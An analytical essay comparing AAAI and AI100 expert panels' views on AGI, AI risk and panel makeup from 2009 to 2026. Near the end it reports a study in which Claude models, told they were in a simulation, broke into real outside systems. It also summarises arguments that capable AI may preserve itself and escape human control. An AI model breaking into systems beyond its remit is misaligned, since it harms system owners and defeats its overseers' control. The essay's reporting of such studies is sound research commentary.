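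Respondents' other answers were cautious about AGI but not hostile to it. 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82% thought the public should control any AGI that private companies developed.

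### How the treatment of risk changed

The 2025 panel had doubts about the route to general AI but took its dangers more seriously than the 2009 panel had. According to its AGI chapter, the AI systems of the day planned poorly over long periods, could not learn continuously, lacked the structured memory of past events that people have, and had trouble with cause and effect.

The chapter on ethics and safety, chaired by Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, set out the case for worrying about loss of control. It argued that people find it hard to specify objectives correctly, so a highly capable system is very likely to pursue something they did not intend. Almost any objective also gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, and people may be unable to stop a system more capable than they are. In 2009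 Horvitz and Selman had linked this fear to popular novels and films, but Conitzer and Russell traced it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

They did not give a probability for this outcome, and much of their chapter covers existing harms such as fraud, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. They argued that researchers should treat immediate harms and long-term dangers together. About 56% of those who answered the ethics questions agreed that the two research communities should coordinate more.

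Conitzer and Russell also offered an explanation for the field's earlier attitude. After several "winters", periods of lost confidence that followed excessive promises, AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. If this is right, the scepticism of 2009 may have come as much from professional habit as from studying the arguments.

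Membership could explain part of the change. Russell, who was not on the first panel, had long argued in public that advanced AI might escape human control, and he co-chaired the relevant chapter for Rossi's panel. But Selman had noticed opinion shifting across the field by about 2014, and AI had improved enormously since 2009. The drafting procedure had also changed. Horvitz and Selman had summarised the views of 25 people, whereas the two chapter chairs on the later panel could develop an argument at length. Because all of this changed between the two panels, nobody can say how much was due to the new members.

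### The survey result in late 2026

Soon after AAAI published the survey, Fortune (2025) contrasted its result with the forecasts of company leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said AGI "could come as early as 2026". By October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, still thought AGI was two to three years away, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*.

AI systems had nevertheless improved very quickly. The panel's chapter on evaluation listed ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, among the tests meant to measure general capabilities. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on the second version. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. AI agents were also finishing software tasks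 that would take a skilled person a day or more, although the panel had stressed poor long-term planning as one of their limits.

This progress does not prove that the 76% were wrong. The systems of late 2026 used more computing power, but they also depended on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), software tools and teams of cooperating agents. People who regard all of these as approaches that already existed in early 2025 will doubt the majority's answer, while those who regard them as substantial additions to scaling will think it still looks right. Both readings are defensible, especially since the panel's chapter on reasoning cited DeepSeek's work on reinforcement learning.

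Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. An estimate of at least half now looks too high for finding mathematical proofs, which language models do well, although symbolic proof checkers often verify the results.

Questions with a date and a clear test are much more informative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a different 2025 survey, in which a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A proof made with AI settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Nobody can score AAAI's question this way. But it asked only whether one route would lead to AGI, so a policymaker who took the 76% to mean that very capable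 AI was far away would have been poorly prepared for 2026.

### Should a field assess itself?

AAAI's researchers were willing to contradict the industry. Fortune pointed out that company leaders' predictions helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and energy, yet most respondents doubted the method on which much of that spending relied. They also criticised their own work, whose weaknesses they see more directly than outsiders do. Three-quarters agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was hindering research, and about 60% disagreed that anyone would soon solve the problem of AI systems making false statements.

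Researchers also have a collective interest in their field's reputation, even if they own no shares in an AI company. The 2009 panel proposed, in a single sentence, educating outsiders about AI's promise and reassuring them about its dangers. Researchers tend to be more optimistic about AI than other people. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of the AI researchers they surveyed thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate poll.

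O'Donovan and colleagues draw on a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. They conclude that readers should be sceptical of assessors with a political or financial stake. The 2009 panel's comfort does not fit this prediction well, unless closeness means something narrower than working in AI. Its members knew how to build AI systems, but hardly anyone in the field was then studying how to control systems more capable than people.

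AI researchers can also be out of date about their own field. Henry Kautz, who chaired the 2025 chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that perception lagged "about a year or two behind the technology". A survey of the whole field would reflect this error as well as researchers' expertise.

Rossi's introduction to the 2025 panel's report said AI researchers should work with psychologists, sociologists, philosophers and economists, and one chapter was about research beyond the AI community, but none of the panel's 25 members came from those fields. The speakers and moderator at AAAI's later public discussion of AGI were also all computer scientists from the panel. Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos spoke and Rossi moderated, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

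Differences within computer science can also matter, and a count of panel members by discipline doesn't capture them. The three chairs of the chapter on reasoning, Hoos, Christian Bessiere and Subbarao Kambhampati, had worked on constraint solving, automated planning and similar formal methods. Only 37.4% of respondents thought a process had to guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and 23.7% thought it had to use a formal system and solver. The chairs took this as a sign that the field might need to better communicate "the importance and success of formal, sound reasoning techniques". Chairs who had spent their careers on neural networks might have seen the same figures as evidence that formal methods were becoming less relevant.

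## The first One Hundred Year Study report, 2016

After the 2008–09 AAAI panel, Eric Horvitz believed that one study could not settle the questions the panel had raised. Early in 2014 he proposed that Stanford University host a hundred-year study, and Stanford agreed that June. The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, 2016), came out in early September 2016. Its 17 panel members considered how AI might change life in a typical North American city over 15 years. They dismissed superhuman machines in half a sentence, expected large benefits from AI, and worried about jobs and biased decisions.

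### Horvitz's memo and the money behind it

*Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014) set out AI100's two tiers, a Standing Committee and a Study Panel. The committee has a rotating membership and recruits a new panel every five years. Each panel spends about a year on its assessment. Horvitz also wanted a faculty director to run the programme and a public archive of its reports and deliberations.

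Horvitz listed 18 topics for future panels, including privacy, democracy, warfare, criminal uses and machine consciousness. Another was loss of control of AI systems, where he asked whether superintelligent machines could come to act against human wishes, how that might happen, and what research would help people understand or prevent it. In a separate entry on safety, he proposed work on specifying and verifying how autonomous systems behave.

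He also argued that delays in putting useful AI to work were already causing deaths and financial losses, and that this harm would "likely continue to outweigh" the concerns some people had voiced. He thought studies should address anxieties about loss of control "even if they are unwarranted", and he asked how such anxiety might slow or stop valuable research.

Eric and Mary Horvitz endowed the study, according to Stanford News (2016). In slides that December, Eric Horvitz wrote that the study would continue as long as Stanford exists. AI100 described the memo's topics as the donors' in slides for a 2015 conference.

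Horvitz, a sponsor, sat on the committee that wrote the first charge and helped choose the panel, which gave him much more influence than the National Academies allow sponsors. He was also managing director of Microsoft Research, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015), and one panel member, Ece Kamar, worked there. The published accounts don't show that he steered the conclusions, and his list of topics was much wider than what the panel covered.

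### A year's work by 17 people

Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, chaired the first Standing Committee. Its other members were Horvitz, Russ Altman, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell, Deirdre Mulligan and Yoav Shoham. Mulligan, who trained in law, was the only member from outside computing and its medical uses.

The committee expected to have several years to shape the project and to involve people from the social sciences and humanities. Grosz and Stone recalled that within a few months AI was entering daily life and attracting so much public interest that the committee decided it could not wait. It wrote the panel's charge in the summer of 2015 and recruited Peter Stone as chair. Stone and the committee chose the rest of the panel, and work began in mid-autumn.

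The panel first brainstormed online, narrowing its topics over several sessions. Members spent a full day drafting sections at AAAI's conference in February 2016, then revised them repeatedly. They met again at another AI conference in July to pick the main messages, which appear as notes in the margins. An editor, Kerry Tremain, helped polish the text.

The Standing Committee also commented on the work. In the acknowledgments, the panel thanked Grosz for "mediating between two large, very passionate committees". That suggests the committees disagreed, but neither published the disagreements. Grosz and Stone describe no outside review. Before publication, Hamilton (2016) sent out the summary and overview from an AAAI address, in an email signed by Grosz, Stone and others. They offered the text as a courtesy, and the release time was already set.

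The published list of members gives this composition count:

| Main discipline | Members | Of whom developers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 12 | At least 5 |
| Aerospace engineering | 1 | 0 |
| Economics | 1 | 0 |
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Physics | 1 | 0 |
| Political science | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | At least 5 |

Two of the placements are debatable. Julie Shah researches robots but held a post in aerospace engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). William Press's post combined computer science and biology, so the count uses the field of his doctorate, physics. Thirteen of the 17 members were insiders, counting Shah. The outsiders were Press, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the lawyer Ryan Calo and the political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian.

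Four members can be identified as developers from their listed affiliations: Kamar, Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics, Astro Teller of X (the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company) and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds AI systems. Stone is listed under his university, but he also co-founded an AI start-up, Cogitai, in 2015. Developers were a minority, and computer scientists held more than two-thirds of the seats. Fourteen members worked in the United States and one each in Canada, India and Israel.

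Many members had also assessed AI's long-term risks before. Stone, Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe had served on the sceptical 2008–09 panel, as had four of the seven Standing Committee members. Brooks had argued in a 2014 essay that AI was a tool, not a threat. Nobody on the 2016 panel was known mainly for research on controlling highly capable AI, although Horvitz had put that subject on his list.

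### Who made the choices

Several decisions settled most of the report's content before anyone revised a sentence.

| Choice | Who made it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Life in 2030, about 15 years ahead | Standing Committee | To show how AI's uses would affect one another and daily life |
| Large cities, then a typical North American city | Standing Committee | Most people live in cities, and there was too little time to cover the world's variety |
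| No military uses | Followed from the Standing Committee's focus on cities | Warfare lay outside the chosen setting |
| Eight domains | Study Panel | It expected AI to matter most in these areas |
| Specialised systems instead of general AI | Mainly the Study Panel | It found no general-purpose AI and thought one was far off |
| Little weight for positions it considered extreme | Study Panel | It wanted a sober assessment |

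The eight domains were transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, employment and entertainment. Grosz, Altman and colleagues (2015), in *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel*, had suggested a somewhat different list that included the environment, urban planning and approaches to governance, none of which became a domain. The panel added home robots, education and entertainment.

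The report left out military uses of AI, a subject on Horvitz's list that governments already cared about, as the Defense Department's request to JASON showed. The Standing Committee acknowledged that the subject was important and said it expected later panels to cover it. The panel's membership cannot explain the omission, because the committee had chosen the report's setting before the panel began work.

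The focus on daily life encouraged the panel to write about products and services, but the charge also left room for general AI. It covered possible advances over the next 15 years and described surprises as likely, including "unanticipated new AI competencies". The panel instead expected AI techniques to advance gradually, though it allowed that small improvements could occasionally produce game-changing applications.

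The panel could have discussed general AI as an uncertain possibility while keeping to its 15-year period. Respondents to the 2012–13 expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* typically gave high-level machine intelligence about an even chance of arriving by 2040–2050, so many of them must have thought it possible by 2030. The decision to treat general AI as fiction therefore seems to have come mostly from the panel's members rather than from the question they received.

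### A sober assessment with a hopeful slant

Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that the panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. The panel applied that standard more strictly to pessimistic views than to optimistic ones. It opened its overview by calling the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional, and said that AI was already changing lives "almost entirely in ways that improve human health, safety, and productivity". It then said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

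The panel scrutinized its hopeful claims much less. It predicted that self-driving vehicles would eliminate traffic jams and parking problems, and that AI would lower the cost of many goods and services, "effectively making everyone better off".

The executive summary is more careful about danger. In it, the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own or was likely to do so soon. This argument covers only the near future, so it doesn't support the further claim that superhuman machines are probably impossible, and the panel offered no other argument for that claim. The panel also used words such as "likely" and "probably" without giving probabilities, so readers cannot tell how confident it was.

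But the panel's own account of intelligence placed calculators, animal brains and human brains on one spectrum, differing in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. It gave the human brain no special status and noted that many systems already exceeded people at particular tasks. If the differences are only ones of degree, it is hard to see why machines should probably never surpass people at every task.

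The report's strongest wording on regulation appears in a margin note: "Poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation would be a tragic mistake." In the main text, the panel called "inappropriate regulatory activity" a tragic mistake and poorly informed regulation only counterproductive. Grosz and Stone repeated the margin note's shortened version among the report's most important messages.

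Hardly anyone defends poorly informed regulation, so the sentence commits the panel to very little. But it does affect the report's tone, as does a warning in the executive summary that fear and suspicion could slow AI or "drive it underground" and so impede work on safety. Horvitz had raised a similar worry about public anxiety in his memo.

The policy advice was less favourable to industry than this language suggests. The panel said policies should encourage innovation "rather than" impose more or stricter rules, but it also praised privacy laws that combined broad mandates with tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement. It wanted technical experts at every level of government and more money for research on fairness, security and privacy. According to Grosz and Stone, it also wanted AI systems to be open, or at least open to reverse engineering, so that academics, officials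 and journalists with no stake in them could evaluate them. This last request suggests that the panel was not writing simply to please AI companies.

### Traces of particular members

Nobody has published a list of who wrote which chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, but the citations and examples offer some clues. The employment chapter is among the gloomiest, and its notes cite Brynjolfsson's work repeatedly. In it, the panel warned that most citizens' labour might eventually be worth too little to pay for a socially acceptable standard of living, and that without new policies the gains might go to a small group at the top. The panel raised a guaranteed basic income as one possible response.

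In another pessimistic passage, in the chapter on entertainment, the panel wrote that media companies might become "Big Brothers" able to control the ideas and online experiences that reach particular people. The notes cite an article by Calo on digital market manipulation. An economist and a lawyer may therefore have made the report more pessimistic about the harms they studied, even though each was the only panel member from their field.

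Developers on the panel may also have influenced the report's wording. The panel described Google's self-driving cars as "completely autonomous", with no human input needed, although test drivers still sat in them and sometimes took over. Google had developed those cars at X, which Teller ran. Readers who distrust developers on panels could reasonably cite this description.

The chapter on home robots suggests that a developer's experience can have the opposite effect. It tells the history of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made by a company Brooks had co-founded, and emphasizes how slowly new uses for home robots had appeared. The panel expected such robots to be limited to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future because reliable hardware is expensive and difficult to make, as someone who had tried to sell robots would know well.

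### Russell's objection

The press focused on the report's reassurance. Digital Trends' headline, *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*, was typical, and very different from the alarmed headlines that followed the 2008–09 panel.

Scientists disagreed about the reassurance as soon as the report appeared. gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, a repost of an *MIT Technology Review* article, collected reactions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, welcomed "a more sober assessment". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who led an organisation concerned with existential risks, said some AI researchers thought the claim about superhuman robots was too pessimistic about the technology. Etzioni defended the panel, saying the fearmongering was "not based on any data".

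Stuart Russell agreed that AI was not an imminent threat. But he said the panel had dismissed people with long-term concerns and so implied that no long-term risk existed. He expanded this objection in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on one of the book's chapters, he addressed the report's sentence about superhuman robots. He wrote that, to his knowledge, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

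Russell complained that the panel gave no argument or evidence, and wondered what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain. He suspected tribalism: researchers had united to defend their field against what they took to be an attack. He found this odd, since their defense was that the field would never achieve its goals.

He read the sentence somewhat uncharitably. The panel wrote "probably", and it was describing a race of robots from the movies, not quite the same thing as any machine with human-level intelligence. But the panel never explained the difference, and two years later Grosz and Stone wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They gave the example that people who see AI drive a car may expect it to fold laundry too, though the two jobs need very different algorithms. That was a fair description of the systems of the day,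 but it does not show that nobody could build a more general one.

Russell's charge of tribalism is harder to assess. Professional loyalty would explain why 13 insiders let an unsupported claim through, but so would a day-long drafting session, a wish to counter lurid press coverage, or agreement among people who had already discussed the subject together. Russell was an insider too, so a panel drawn entirely from AI researchers could have included the opposing view. He made the subject sound "bizarrely normal, respectable," according to *Book Review* (2020) on the blog Slate Star Codex.

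### Too few fields and too few countries

Other readers complained that the panel came from too few disciplines and places. Grosz and Stone agreed. They had wanted a panel diverse in expertise, region, gender and career stage, and they blamed the shortened schedule for the limited range of fields and regions. In response, the Standing Committee recruited more members from the social sciences and humanities and began designing a more inclusive way to plan and report future studies.

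Haste is a plausible explanation for the panel's makeup, because people recruiting quickly tend to turn to colleagues they know. The committee also limited the charge to North American cities partly because it had no time to study others. That focus then gave it some reason to recruit North Americans. Adding a few Europeans or Africans to the panel would not have broadened the charge, which the committee had already set.

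In October 2016, *Nature* published the best-known statement of the social scientists' case, by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, and Calo, who had just served on the AI100 panel. They did not mention the panel's report. They argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals, courts and police departments, and that there were no agreed methods for assessing how such systems affected people over time.

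Crawford and Calo described three common responses and found none sufficient. Companies complied with rules and fixed problems after complaints. Designers tried to build users' values into products, but usually assumed that the product would go ahead. Philosophers and others devised thought experiments, such as a driverless car choosing whom to kill. They wanted a fourth approach, which would draw on philosophy, law, sociology, anthropology and other fields to examine a system's effects on everyone it touched, at every stage from conception to regulation.

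One of their examples shows what this might have added to the AI100 report. A hospital's AI system learned to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications, but wrongly recommended sending patients with asthma home. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care. Someone who studied the hospital's routines might have caught this error, which an engineer looking only at the data could easily miss.

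The two groups also emphasized different aspects of predictive policing. The AI100 panel acknowledged that predictive tools might target innocent people, but stressed that well-deployed ones could reduce human bias. It even suggested that AI might reduce discrimination overall because programs are easier to audit than people. Crawford and Calo cited evidence from an actual deployment, a study of Chicago's attempt to predict who would be involved in shootings. The study found that the program made certain people more likely to attract police attention without reducing crime.

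Adding more social scientists to the panel would probably not have satisfied Russell, however. He wanted more attention to long-term danger. Crawford and Calo agreed with the panel that the public worried too much about what they called the "robot apocalypse", and they wanted it to get less attention. People who complain that a panel is too narrow may want quite different things from a broader one.

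Grosz and Stone thought the report had influenced policy despite these shortcomings, and wrote that it had helped shape a series of White House workshops and the resulting reports. The four workshops that Crawford and Calo describe took place between May and July 2016, before the report was published, so any influence on them must have come through panel members or drafts. Finland's prime minister also invited Stone to speak at the announcement of a national AI strategy in February 2017.

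### The projections in late 2026

The panel's forecasts run to 2030, so some could still come true. Its account of general systems is now the most outdated part. The panel wrote that each application typically needed years of specialised research and "careful, unique construction". It also quoted a list of abilities that made human intelligence unmatched in versatility, including proving theorems, summarising information, making art and music, and writing histories. General-purpose models now do all of these, often very well.

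The panel was too optimistic about cars. It said autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace" and repeated a prediction that self-driving cars would be widely adopted by 2020. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but humans still drive on most journeys. The panel was right to be cautious about home robots, since robot vacuum cleaners are still the only kind that many households own.

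The report's forecast for medical imaging has held up well. The panel doubted that radiology would become fully automatic by 2030 but expected AI to help sort images and provide a second check. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reported a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it.

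In education, the panel was right that computers would not replace schoolteachers. But it expected progress mainly from online courses, virtual reality and tutoring programs built for teaching, and many students turned to general-purpose chatbots instead. It did better on entertainment, where it predicted that people would talk to their devices in increasingly human-like ways and that amateurs would find it much easier to compose music and make films.

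The panel also predicted that older forms of AI would return once researchers met the limits of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. This has partly happened. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, and a day later the proof was in Lean, a language for checking proofs (OpenAI, 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Neural networks found the proof, but Lean belongs to the tradition of formal logic that the panel had seen losing ground.

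The panel thought AI would replace tasks before it replaced whole jobs. Software development at Anthropic fits this so far. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reported that the company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. But an AI company is not a typical employer, and it is still unclear whether the panel's longer-term worry about the value of labour will prove right.

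The panel thought it unlikely that near-term systems would "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people", and that judgement was sound for the years just after 2016. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Their behaviour is less like rebellion than like the problem Russell worried about, in which machines pursue an assigned objective without regard to what it leaves out.

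The Standing Committee had hoped that later readers would learn from the report's failures as well as its successes. To that end, it charged the next study's panel with reflecting on the first report and identifying what had changed, according to AI100.

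## The second and third One Hundred Year Study reports, 2021 and 2026

In September 2021, AI100's second panel published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman and colleagues, 2021), and its third published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. Together with the 2016 report, they are the closest thing to a repeated measurement of expert opinion on AI. The same institution has convened a panel about every five years, the last two panels answered the same core questions, and most of the authors were new each time. Julie Shah was the only member of the 2016 panel to serve again in 2021. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, served in both 2021 and 2026.

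### Two workshops and fourteen questions

Grosz and Stone blamed haste for the first panel's narrow membership. The Standing Committee had more time before the second study, and its members by then included Mary Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research, and Judy Wajcman, a sociologist at the London School of Economics.

In 2019 the committee sponsored two workshops to help it decide what to ask. "Prediction in Practice" covered systems that predict how people will behave, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the social circumstances those systems leave out. "Coding Caring" covered the use of AI in caring for people, including how gender and working conditions affect care. The committee wrote the panel's charge in the summer of 2020 and recruited Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, as chair. The panel began work that autumn.

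Two of the charge's 14 questions came from the workshops. The other twelve were standing questions for every later panel to answer again. The standing questions begin with the science: pictures that capture AI's progress, its most important advances, the most inspiring open challenges, what researchers have learned about human intelligence, and the prospects for more general AI. They then cover public opinion, the duties of governments, the roles of universities and companies, the most promising opportunities, the most pressing dangers, and AI's effects on social and economic relationships. The last question is whether "building in how we think" works as an engineering strategy in the long run.

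The 2016 panel received a setting, a large city, and chose its own topics within it. Littman's panel, by contrast, had to answer the question "What are the most pressing dangers of AI?" even if its members thought the dangers were small. The committee thereby guaranteed a chapter on dangers, but it also asked about opportunities, so it did not push the whole report towards alarm.

### Who counted as an insider in 2021

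| Main discipline | Members | Of whom developers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7 | 2 |
| Law | 2 | 1 |
| Aerospace engineering | 1 | 0 |
| Economics | 1 | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 0 |
| Political science | 1 | 0 |
| Psychology | 1 | 0 |
| Public policy | 1 | 0 |
| Science and technology studies | 1 | 0 |
| Sociology | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | At least 4 |

Computer scientists held 12 of the 17 seats in 2016 but seven in 2021. Twelve of the 2021 members worked mainly at universities. The two computer scientists from industry were Craig Boutilier of Google and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Two other members had less clear-cut ties to AI developers. Guy Berger was an economist at LinkedIn, which uses AI to match people with jobs but is not mainly an AI company. Gillian Hadfield was a law professor at the University of Toronto who also advised OpenAI on policy. Twelve members worked in the United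 States, two in Britain, and one each in Canada, Japan and Australia.

According to the report's abstract, each author was "deeply rooted in AI research". Brown University instead stressed in its press release that the authors included experts in psychology, sociology and public policy.

Both descriptions depend on a broad definition of who belongs to the field. In the preface, which The Science of Where Magazine reposted, the panel claimed an "insider's" perspective for people whose main job is to create AI algorithms or study their influence on society. A sociologist who studies workplace surveillance is an insider by that definition. If only people who mainly do AI research count, the panel had eight insiders: the seven computer scientists and Shah. Steven Sloman, a psychologist best known for studying how people overestimate their own understanding, is hard to count as an insider even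 by AI100's definition.

AI100 still recruits both researchers who build AI systems and researchers who study their effects, but it seems less settled on how to describe them. Stanford HAI, the institute that administers AI100, called the Standing Committee "AI insiders" in *Mike Wooldridge* (2026), an early notice for a talk on the third report, and "AI experts" in the later notice, *AI100* (2026).

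### The dangers the 2021 panel chose

Littman's panel concluded that AI had reached an inflection point. Its successes had moved it out of the laboratory and into people's lives, which made it urgent to think seriously about the risks. The 2016 panel had expected AI to improve life almost everywhere and had worried that public fear might slow AI down.

The 2021 panel gave most space to techno-solutionism, the belief that AI is a cure-all rather than a tool. Its members argued that each advance in AI increases the temptation to apply it to every social problem, and that technology often creates larger problems while solving smaller ones. A system that automates applications for social services can be so rigid that it shuts out migrants and others whose circumstances do not fit its categories. Algorithms can also be biased, although some people assume they will always be less biased than a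 person. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool because it had learned from past hiring to favour men.

The panel also worried that officials in the justice system may treat a statistical prediction about a person as a certainty. It cited a study of one American city where predictive policing software sent police disproportionately to poor and non-white neighbourhoods. The 2016 panel had been more hopeful about such tools. The other two dangers with their own headings were disinformation, which the panel considered a threat to democracy, and discrimination in medicine.

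The panel gave loss of control two sentences at the start of the chapter. It wrote that "losing meaningful control" of AI systems becomes more concerning as they grow more capable and as society depends on them more. It added that researchers were trying to make systems rely less on explicit objectives, which are easy to specify wrongly. Stuart Russell had made this argument in *Human Compatible*, so the panel had taken account of at least part of the objection to its predecessor. But it gave no probability or timescale for losing control. It then mentioned machines that can "spy and even kill at scale", and moved on to what it called subtler dangers.

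The panelists' disciplines probably help explain this selection. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, and Karen Levy, a sociologist, had both studied how employers monitor workers, and nobody on the panel worked mainly on controlling highly capable AI. The workshops had also drawn attention to social services, courts and care before the committee recruited anyone, so the charge and the membership favored similar topics.

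The chapters on the two workshop questions show how closely they matched. In one, the panel described building a predictive system for public use as a political project as well as a technical one, and argued that the system's success depends heavily on how officials fit it into existing institutions. In the other, on care, the panel accepted that some patients might prefer a robot's help with intimate tasks, but wanted AI to support relationships between carers and patients, not replace them. Shannon Vallor, the panel's philosopher, had made a similar case in a 2011 paper on robot carers. She may have influenced the chapter, but the committee had already chosen the subject.

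One passage offers more direct evidence that disciplines mattered. The panel credited research inspired by the social sciences and humanities with showing that AI researchers who concentrate too much on benchmarks can move further from systems that serve people's needs. Many AI researchers now hold this view, and a panel of computer scientists could have reached it too, but this panel explicitly attributed it to that research.

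### What the 2021 panel failed to foresee

The 2021 panel thought fully general AI was still far off, but it saw encouraging progress in systems that learned from unlabelled text and systems that could learn more than one task. The last of the standing questions was whether to build human knowledge into machines. The panel suggested that the recent dominance of deep learning might be coming to an end, and that researchers would probably also need hand-coded methods, faster processors and more data.

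Deep learning became far more dominant instead. ChatGPT appeared 14 months later, and most of the progress after that came from scaling up the transformer, the type of neural network behind it. The 2021 panel had listed independent mathematical discovery as an open challenge, but the 2026 panel counted mathematics among the fields AI was already transforming. Michael Wooldridge, the University of Oxford computer scientist who chaired the third panel, included the earlier misjudgement in his talk at Stanford. Stanford HAI had announced that the talk would cover why "the field's own insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go".

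The evidence was available at the time. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors, in 2020. In August 2021 more than a hundred Stanford researchers published a long study of what they called foundation models, large systems that people can adapt to many tasks. Littman's panel discussed GPT-3.

The panel's specialties may help to explain the mistake. Its seven computer scientists worked mainly on subjects such as reinforcement learning, machine learning for medicine, analogy and automated reasoning. None worked mainly on language, where transformers were advancing fastest, and none was building the largest language models. Counting members by discipline would not reveal this gap, because all seven would be listed under computer science. The gap is also a reason not to exclude developers altogether, because in 2021 the people best placed to observe scaling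 worked for a handful of companies. But many language researchers also underestimated scaling, so adding one or two to the panel might have changed little.

### The third panel

The 2026 panel had 12 members, five fewer than either earlier panel. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) names Wooldridge, Walsh, Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026) adds three who work in Germany: Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn, Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

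All seven of these members trained in computing, although Rahwan now studies how people and machines behave together and could count as a social scientist. Even if the other five members all came from other fields, computer scientists would make up at least half the panel, compared with 41% in 2021. Norvig, who has combined a Stanford fellowship with work at Google, and Hooker, who co-founded the start-up Adaption Labs, both count as developers. Only those two of the seven work in the United States, so at most seven of the panel's 12 members do.

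Flek and Gurevych both specialise in language processing, and Hooker has studied large models for years. The third panel therefore had the expertise that the second lacked, though by 2026 the importance of language models was clear to non-specialists too.

### Twelve takeaways

The panel answered the twelve standing questions again and added two "deep dives" on particular subjects. It also compared events since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's main conclusions, which in brief are:

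1. Scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years but is running short of data and computing power, so progress is shifting towards reasoning and computing done while a model works on its answer.
2. AI is already transforming creative work, mathematics and software development, which people had thought were beyond it.
3. AI is speeding up science and raising new scientific challenges.
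4. Investment in AI infrastructure has no precedent. It supports parts of the US economy, feeds fears of a bubble, and strains supplies of energy and fresh water.
5. A small number of American and Chinese organisations dominate frontier AI.
6. Cybersecurity has become a major area of misuse, and one where powerful AI systems might cause real harm.
7. Military AI has gone from speculation to active wars.
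8. People can no longer assume that photographs and recordings are trustworthy evidence.
9. AI is changing billions of lives, but the public has had little say in it.
10. Risks that once looked like science fiction are emerging, and existing ethical concerns need more attention than ever.
11. Governance is fragmented, and governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security.
12. Few people predicted today's AI, and if the pace continues, the next five years should be just as surprising.

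The German press release, idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), is blunter about who should expect disruption. Its second takeaway also warns that other fields whose members consider them immune to AI may soon change fundamentally. It adds mathematicians and programmers to the journalists, musicians and shopkeepers whose work technology has overturned in the past 30 years. The third takeaway says that research that used to take years now takes months or weeks.

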